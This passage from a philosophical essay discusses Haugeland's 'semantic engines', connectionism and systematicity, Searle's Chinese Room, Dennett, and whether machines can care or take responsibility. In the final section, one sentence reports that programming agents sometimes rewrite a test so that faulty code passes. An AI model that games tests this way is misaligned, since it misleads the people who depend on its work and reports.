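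The symbolic approach can readily explain this. If the thought that John loves Mary is made of separate symbols for John, loving and Mary, with a rule for combining them, then the same symbols and rule also produce the thought that Mary loves John. A network could instead have one unit for "John loves Mary" and be unable to represent "Mary loves John", because nothing about networks in general requires it to have a unit for both.

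Fodor and Pylyshyn expected connectionists to reply that a network can also have symbols and operations that depend on their structure. They answered that a network that doesn't guarantee systematicity is a bad model of the mind, while one that guarantees it through such symbols and operations is just a way of building a symbol system out of units. The second kind of network might interest neuroscientists the way transistors interest computer engineers, but the psychology would still be GOFAI's.

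Smolensky denied that these are the only two possibilities. His *tensor product* method represents each person and each role as a list of numbers, multiplies them together, and adds up the results. Take John as (1, 0), Mary as (0, 1), the lover's role as (1, 0) and the loved one's as (0, 1). Multiplying each number for a person by each number for a role gives four products, one for each of four units:

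| | Lover's part | Loved one's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The same ingredients produce two different thoughts. If the numbers for the people and the roles are less tidy, every unit can help represent both people at once, and further multiplication can still recover who loves whom. But no separate piece of the network is then the symbol for John.

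Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that ingredients you can recover only by calculation are not really there, so they can't cause anything. They added that Smolensky had shown only that a network could be systematic, when he needed to explain why minds always are. The first objection has some force, but the second applies equally to GOFAI, because a programmer can easily write a grammar in which John can only be the lover. Both approaches need a further explanation of why minds have the systematic kind of design.

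Later experiments have changed the debate. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught people a small invented language in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles. "Dax" might mean a red circle, and "fep" might mean repeating the word before it three times, so "dax fep" means three red circles. From a few examples, people worked out about 80 per cent of new combinations correctly. A standard network with no built-in machinery for symbols, trained on a long series of similar puzzles, each with its own hidden grammar, also got about 80 per cent right and made some of the same kinds of mistake. On two established tests, however, it failed completely when the answers were longer than those in training or the sentences had new structures.

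Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, tested whether such special training is necessary. They trained ordinary networks on some combinations of simple components and tested them on new combinations. As long as the training examples covered the components well enough, enlarging the network and the training set was sufficient for it to generalise. When a network succeeded, a simple linear calculation could recover the separate components from its internal activity. By contrast, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), a position paper, argues that Lake and Baroni's method works only in a narrow setting and that no network has yet learned to be systematic as people are.

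The claim that networks without built-in symbols can't be systematic is no longer plausible. The other half of the dilemma is that a systematic network merely implements a symbol system. The linear calculation gives Fodor and Pylyshyn some support here, since it finds the parts of a combination inside the network. But nobody built those parts in, and explaining how the network acquired them, or why it fails on longer answers, requires looking at its training and its weights. The network level therefore can't be as irrelevant to psychology as transistors are to chess.

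### Does a network have beliefs?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon draw a more alarming conclusion from connectionism in their 1990 paper. They begin with an assumption of everyday psychology, that beliefs are distinct and can separately cause what we do. Alice might go to her office because she wants to send an email or to talk to her assistant. She may have had both reasons, but we assume there is a fact about which one made her go.

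They then trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, it also gave sensible answers about some statements it had not seen. But no single weight or unit stored "Dogs have fur". All the weights were involved in every answer, so it made no sense to ask which of the stored statements caused a given output.

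Next they trained a second network on the same sixteen statements and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights were different throughout. In everyday psychology, both networks would be said to believe that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and his co-authors could find nothing common to the two sets of weights that could count as that belief. They concluded that if people's memories work like this, then beliefs as we normally think of them don't exist. Akman rightly stresses the "if", since the paper leaves open whether connectionism is true.

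Paul Churchland is more enthusiastic in his chapter about replacing beliefs and sentences with networks, at least in the theory of knowledge. Jay Rosenberg replies in the next chapter. He admires what networks can do but doubts that they help us understand as much as Churchland thinks.

Andy Clark's "The Presence of a Symbol", first published in 1992, disagrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn and also with Ramsey's group. Both sides expect a symbol to be something you could find by looking inside the system. Clark argues that whether a symbol is present depends on the system that uses it and, as Akman adds, on the environment that system is in. For example, you can't read the square barcode on a ticket, but its information is as plain to a scanner as printed words are to you. Likewise, "Dogs have fur" may be available to a network even if somebody studying its table of weights can't see it there.

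Clark answers the claim that the belief is absent well, but his answer about Alice is weaker, because a network can use all its stored information without there being a fact about which item caused what it did on a particular occasion.

Some later evidence suggests that large networks are less tangled than the small one. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) changed the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while leaving most of its other knowledge intact. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the best place to make such a change is often not where the fact seems to be stored. So researchers can alter something like a single belief, but that doesn't prove that the model stores it in one place.

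### Robots without a central model

All these writers agree that thinking involves representations of some kind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" that much of intelligence needs none. He complains that GOFAI researchers do the hard part themselves. A classic program could work out how to reach some bananas by standing on a chair, but only because a programmer had told it that a chair is a thing people can sit or stand on. In Brooks's view, getting from the sight of an actual chair to that description is most of the work. Seeing and moving also took far longer to evolve than reasoning, which he takes as a sign that they were harder to develop.

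Brooks builds robots in layers, each of which connects sensing directly to action. In his first robot of this kind, the lowest layer used sonar to keep the robot away from obstacles. The second made it wander, and the third picked out distant places and steered the robot toward them. Each layer worked without the ones above it, and a higher layer could override a lower one's signals, but no layer built a map for the others to use. Brooks argues that the world is its own best model, so a robot can sense its surroundings again when it needs information.

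One of his laboratory's later robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. When it found a can, it stopped in front of it. The arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped turning and extended the arm, without receiving any message about the can. The hand closed when something came between its fingers. You could describe Herbert from the intentional stance as wanting cans, although it contains no symbol for a can.

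According to Akman, Brooks is careful to say that he works purely from engineering considerations, and that philosophers may use his robots as examples on any side of their debates. This caution is sensible, because although Herbert shows how much a machine can do without a central model, it dealt with things in front of it. It is much harder to see how a robot could plan a future trip or regret a past one without representing absent things internally.

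### A governor for a steam engine

Timothy van Gelder makes the most general case against computation, using an eighteenth-century engineering problem. A steam engine in a cotton mill had to run at a steady speed, even though the load and steam pressure kept changing. Somebody had to adjust the throttle valve, and engineers wanted a device, called a *governor*, to do it automatically.

A programmer would probably design a governor that goes through a cycle:

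1. Measure the speed of the engine's flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, and calculate how much to change it and how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve, then go back to step 1.

This is a small automatic formal system. It has tokens that stand for the speed and the pressure, and rules for operating on them.

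James Watt's governor does the job with none of this. A vertical spindle, driven by the flywheel, has two hinged arms with a metal ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. The arms are linked to the valve, so raising them lets in less steam and the engine slows. When it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again. Van Gelder gives an equation for the arms:

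d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, *n* is a constant for the gearing, *l* is the length of the arms, *g* is gravity and *r* is friction at the hinges. The left side is the acceleration of the arms. On the right, the first term is the effect of the spinning, which pushes the arms out, the second is the effect of gravity, which pulls them down, and the third is the effect of friction, which slows them. A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the valve setting, which depends on θ. The arm angle and the engine speed therefore change each other continuously and simultaneously.

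The angle of the arms may seem to represent the engine's speed. When the arms are at rest at an angle above zero, the equation reduces to cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). If the arms are half a metre long, a spindle turning at 5 radians a second (about 48 revolutions a minute) holds them at 38 degrees, and one turning at 6 radians a second holds them at 57 degrees. You could paint a scale on the device and read off the speed.

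Van Gelder thinks it is a mistake to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The two correspond only while the speed is steady, when the governor has nothing to correct. When the speed changes, it determines how the arms accelerate, and their angle also depends on their earlier position and velocity. The equations describe the whole relationship without using the concept of representation, so adding it explains nothing further. He proposes that cognition may be like this, a set of quantities continuously changing one another. His examples include work by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, who model a decision as a preference that drifts between options while a person deliberates, until it is strong enough for the person to act.

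The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses the angle to respond to the speed. This is close to Clark's idea that a symbol depends on its user, and it seems right about the governor. A representation can lag behind what it represents, as a thermometer's reading does. But Bechtel's reply only partly defends the computational view. Even if the angle represents the speed, Watt's governor has no tokens or rules for moving them, so it isn't a semantic engine.

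Akman quotes van Gelder's claim that the governor is "preferable to the Turing machine as an archetype for models of cognition". He calls it chilling, and writes that he would like to believe the programme will prove barren. This hope is not an argument, and it was too pessimistic about models of movement and simple decisions, where researchers still use dynamical equations. But the governor is a poor archetype for the kinds of thought that GOFAI handled best, such as proofs and chess plans, which nobody has explained with a few coupled equations.

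## Whether syntax can take care of semantics

In the last pages of "Semantic Engines", Haugeland describes two ways cognitive science could turn out to be wrong. The first, which he calls the *hollow shell* strategy, is to argue that a machine might act exactly as if it understood but would still understand nothing, because it lacks some further thing that he labels "X". The second, the *poor substitute* strategy, is to argue that no machine will ever act that well. He compares the first to saying that no drink made from coal tar would be wine, whatever it tasted like, and the second to saying that nobody will ever get coal tar to taste like wine.

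Haugeland thought the "poor substitute" strategy was much more likely to succeed. So although he coined the slogan about syntax and semantics, he did not endorse it as an account of people. He accepted it for arithmetic and logic but doubted that it would extend to common sense.

### Whose meaning is it?

Haugeland considers three candidates for X: consciousness, original intentionality and caring. He deals with consciousness quickly, arguing that cognitive scientists can say almost nothing about it, but neither can anyone else, so nobody has grounds to insist that understanding requires it or that a sophisticated machine would lack it.

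The objection from original intentionality is that a computer's symbols mean only what people take them to mean, as smoke signals do. John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument of this kind. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese writing, and he looks up the shapes and copies out others in reply. His answers are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he hasn't understood a word. Since he has done everything a computer running the same program would do, he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

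In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Costas Pagondiotis asked Haugeland about this argument. Haugeland agreed that the man in the room wouldn't understand Chinese but said this was beside the point, because the man does the processor's job and nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand. The hope was that the whole system, including the rules and the store of knowledge, would understand.

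Searle answered this in his original paper by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and works outdoors, so that he is the whole system. Searle says the man still doesn't understand Chinese. But Chalmers (1992) reports in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* that many people think Searle is confusing two systems that are in the same place. "Semantic Engines" makes a similar point about computers, where one box can be both a LISP machine and a chess player. If you ask the man in English whether he understands Chinese, you find out only about the English speaker. This removes Searle's reason for denying that the other system understands, though it gives no reason to think that it does.

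Searle later put the argument more briefly: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form isn't sufficient for content, so running a program isn't sufficient for having a mind. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) accepts the slogan as logicians use it, to mean that formal relations between sentences can mirror relations between their meanings, within known limits. But he denies that the mirroring gives the machine any meaning of its own.

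Ellerman (1995) uses logic as a model for this position. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes its premises true. It is provable if you can derive the conclusion from the premises using the rules. In elementary logic the valid arguments are exactly the provable ones, but validity and provability are still different. A mind and a machine might likewise give all the same answers while doing different things. That is possible, but the example doesn't show which of the two things people do. If neurons respond only to chemicals and voltages, then brains also seem to work formally.

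Daniel Dennett thinks that they are. His own use of "semantic engine", in "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981), differs from Haugeland's. A pocket calculator is a semantic engine in Haugeland's sense, because its outputs consistently make sense as arithmetic. In Dennett's sense, a semantic engine would have to respond to meanings directly, and no physical thing can do that. Dennett (2010), in *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy*, calls brains *syntactic engines* that can mimic the competence of semantic engines. His 1981 paper gives the example of an animal that needs to know when it has eaten. It makes do with a detector for friction in the throat followed by a stretched stomach, which works because in ordinary life these usually go with food. (The term has since picked up a third sense. Boltuc (2017), in *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*, uses it for systems that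 can work out what ambiguous language means in context.)

The difference between Haugeland and Dennett is partly verbal, since both would describe the calculator's workings in the same way. But if nothing physical responds directly to meaning, as Dennett's usage implies, then people are in the same position as the computer, and Searle cannot say that the computer lacks a direct response to meaning that people have.

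Dennett also rejects the argument that borrowed meaning must ultimately come from something whose meaning is absolutely original. He compares meaning to mammals, which developed gradually from animals that were not mammals, with no sharp line between the two. The rule that every mammal has a mammal for a mother therefore doesn't force us to accept either an infinite line of mammals or a clear first one. Meaning may also have developed gradually, from chemistry that had none. This is a good answer to the demand for a starting point, but it doesn't settle to what degree a given computer has meaning of its own.

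Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, tells a story to argue that meaning can still explain something even if form alone determines what a system does. A wire connects two boxes. When scientists press button *a* on one box, a red light flashes on the other, and when they press *b*, a green light flashes. Each press sends 10,000 bits down the wire, in a new pattern every time. The scientists can trace every step inside both boxes, but they can't find out what the patterns that turn on the red light have in common. If they alter a pattern on its way, an amber light usually comes on instead.

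The builders eventually explain that each box contains a computer with a large store of facts. Button *a* makes the first box send an English sentence that is true according to its store, and *b* makes it send a false one. The second box checks the sentence against its own store, and flashes amber if it isn't a proper sentence. Both boxes respond only to the form of what they receive, but nobody could explain compactly what the red patterns share without mentioning truth. Searle could accept all this and reply that the truths belong to the builders, but the story does show that semantic explanations of a purely formal machine can be more than decorative.

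Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, argues that researchers need semantics even to find the syntax. He is responding to Stephen Stich, who wanted psychologists to keep the idea of sentences in the head but drop the idea that these sentences mean anything. Suppose Alf believes that eggs are poisonous, sees an egg, and leaves it alone. His brain has many physical properties, and only some of them belong to the syntax of his thoughts. For Crane, these are the properties that make Alf's beliefs lead to one another and to his avoiding the egg, and researchers can't identify them without already taking the beliefs to be about eggs and poison.

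Crane allows that anybody can invent shapes and rules and call the rules "syntax". Peg solitaire is an example, and it has no semantics. But somebody made up the rules of peg solitaire, whereas psychologists have to discover the brain's. So even if the semantics of thought would take care of itself once the syntax was right, psychologists still couldn't work out the syntax first and leave the semantics for later.

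Chalmers thinks Searle's argument is more plausible against GOFAI than against connectionism. A GOFAI program manipulates the symbol ELEPHANT, and that same symbol stands for elephants. A programmer could replace it throughout with another label and the program would run as before, so nothing about the symbol itself ties it to elephants. A connectionist network computes with individual units, which stand for nothing by themselves. Elephants are represented by a pattern across many units. If you swapped the patterns for elephants and dogs, the network would stop working properly, because each part of a pattern has its own effect on what happens next.

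Haugeland denied that such a network has tokens at all, while Chalmers counts the units and connections as tokens. They agree that the units and connections are not symbols for the things the network deals with. Chalmers adds that "syntax is not sufficient for semantics" can't be true without qualification, because brains have thoughts and yet obey the laws of physics, which don't refer to meaning. He suggests that Searle is entitled to claim at most that rules for moving certain symbols can't give those same symbols meaning.

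This weakens Searle's argument but doesn't explain where a network's meaning comes from. The structure of a pattern might explain why a network treats elephants more like hippopotamuses than like apples, but it is much less clear how structure alone could make the pattern represent elephants.

The philosopher James Fetzer had argued that computers don't interpret signs, because the marks they handle are signs only for their users. In "Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind" (2012), the computer scientist William Rapaport replied that enough syntax amounts to semantics. He argued that people interpret a sign by connecting one thing in their heads with another. When you learn the word "dog", you link your internal representation of the word with one that comes from seeing dogs. Both are inside you, so the link is a relation between symbols, and a computer with a camera could have one too.

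Searle replies that a robot's camera would only send the man in the room more symbols he can't read. But he again assumes that if anything in the room understands, it must be the man.

### Do machines act well enough?

The poor substitute strategy depends on how well computers perform. In 1981 Haugeland observed that they did well where the relevant considerations were few and well defined, as in chess. He thought it an open question whether everyday intelligence was just a more complicated case of the same thing.

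By the time he spoke to Pagondiotis, Haugeland thought that GOFAI had failed. He took his example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who asked in 1960 how a program could translate "The box was in the pen". The pen could be a fountain pen or a child's playpen. A person knows that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen. A program can store the sizes of all these objects, but it still has to determine that size is the relevant fact. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen. Going through every combination of stored facts leads to the same combinatorial explosion as in chess. Haugeland called the results of a generation's work on this problem "never better than dismal", though he didn't claim to have an argument that it was insoluble in principle. He thought GOFAI's neglect of perception and skill was an even deeper fault.

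Present-day language models usually understand sentences like Bar-Hillel's, at least in the sense that they translate them correctly. They have also passed the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the machine. In "What Is Mind Design?", written in 1996, Haugeland did not expect a machine to pass it soon.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with students and people recruited online for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, interrogators chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 per cent. ELIZA, a simple program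 from the 1960s, was chosen 23 per cent of the time.

Haugeland was right that no machine would pass the Turing test soon, since it took almost thirty years. Five minutes of chat is a rather weak test of common sense. The gap between 36 and 73 per cent came from the instructions alone, so the interrogators were evidently judging manner as much as intelligence.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, measuring how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

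By that measure, the agents of late 2025 were a very poor substitute for freelancers. Haugeland suggested looking for a pattern in such failures. If agents fail on long projects because they can't tell which details matter, they still have the old problem of relevance, though in a milder form.

But the poor substitute strategy predicts that machines will *never* seem to have the full range of human common sense, and one early score can't establish that prediction. Language models' success with sentences like Bar-Hillel's, which GOFAI couldn't handle for a generation, makes it harder to believe.

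Language models do not vindicate GOFAI, and they fit awkwardly into Haugeland's categories. From the outside, a language model looks like a formal system whose positions are strings of words and parts of words and whose moves add one more. The strings mostly make sense when read as ordinary English, so the model arguably meets his looser definition of a semantic engine. But GOFAI researchers had bet that they could write down the knowledge and the rules themselves, and nobody wrote the rules for a language model's moves. Arithmetic on billions of weights, learned from examples, determines which word is likely to come next. Haugeland had wanted rules that preserve making sense in the way that logic preserves truth. Language models usually do make sense, but nobody can state the rules or guarantee that the text will make sense.

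The contrast is clearest in mathematics, where people now use both kinds of machine together. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose an AI model writes a proof of this and passes it to a proof checker, a program that looks only at the form of each step and accepts the step only if it follows the rules. The slogan is literally true of the checker, as long as the axioms and rules are sound and the program has no bugs.

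The model that finds the proof has no such guarantee. It can write a convincing step that is wrong, so it needs the checker. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as Fermat's theorem, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

### Does a machine have to care?

Caring was the candidate for X that interested Haugeland most. In a 1979 paper, "Understanding Natural Language", he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Two years later, while explaining cognitive science on behalf of its supporters, he treated the same objection as unproven. It rests on the intuition that you don't really mean what you say unless something is at stake for you. People who conclude that computers couldn't care about anything are picturing them as cold calculators, and the accuracy of that picture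 is what is in dispute. If cognitive science is right, some semantic engines do care, because people are semantic engines.

In "What Is Mind Design?" he made caring part of an account of understanding. He imagines a system that can tell various kinds of things apart, and calls each distinction it makes a *proto-concept*. The system understands the things it is dealing with to the extent that it meets three conditions:

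1. It takes responsibility for applying its proto-concepts correctly.
2. It takes responsibility for whether the proto-concepts themselves fit the world.
3. It takes a firm stand on what can and cannot happen.

Suppose you weigh a sealed flask before and after a chemical reaction and the weights differ. If you hold that matter can't just vanish, you have to check the scales and the seal. If you repeat the experiment many times and never find a mistake, you may have to change your idea of matter or of what is possible. Someone who rules nothing out would have no reason to check anything. Haugeland thought that only people met these conditions, but he meant this as an observation about the animals and machines of the time, and said he knew of no barrier in principle to others meeting them.

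Ten years later he was more definite. He told Pagondiotis that something can be about the world only if it can be wrong about the world, and that this requires someone who minds being wrong. His example is scientists, who risk being wrong by holding theories that rule out some possible observations. A person who didn't care when an observation conflicted with a theory couldn't be a scientist. Scientists can usually resolve the conflict, but when they can't, they need a deeper kind of responsibility, the willingness to give up the whole theory. He was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of taking responsibility for what they value and do.

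His reason was that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer has to run whichever program has the highest priority. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to reply that a person who refuses out of love or conscience is only following a higher-priority rule.

That argument is weak, and his own 1981 essay suggests an answer. A person can't refuse to obey the laws that govern neurons, either. If one object can be several machines at different levels, the fact that a computer must follow its program doesn't settle whether the system the program produces can reject an instruction. Language models do decline requests. You could say this is only their training, but people's consciences also owe something to their upbringing.

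The three conditions from 1996 are harder to dismiss. Brian Cantwell Smith drew on Haugeland's ideas in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a book about machine learning. He called what computers do *reckoning* and reserved *judgment* for systems committed to the world their representations are about. He thought the systems of the time could only reckon.

The evidence about current models is mixed. When a programming agent's code fails a test, the agent will often look for the mistake and fix it, which resembles meeting the first condition. But agents sometimes rewrite the test so that the faulty code passes, as you would expect from something that didn't much care about being wrong. People do this too, and we don't conclude that they understand nothing. The second condition is more of a problem. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people are using it, so it can change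 its approach within a task but can't permanently revise the distinctions it makes. This limit comes from how companies run the models, and further training can change the weights.

The strongest reply to this line of thought is still the one Haugeland gave in 1981. A book does nothing with the opinions written in it, which is one reason we attribute them to its author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them when challenged, and change them when it met contrary evidence, so it would be very hard to deny that they were its own. Anyone who still thinks the robot doesn't care needs a test for caring other than how it acts, and the 1996 conditions don't provide one. If taking responsibility is a matter of what a system does, engineers may one day build a machine that does it. If it is something more, Haugeland would have to explain how we know that other people do it.
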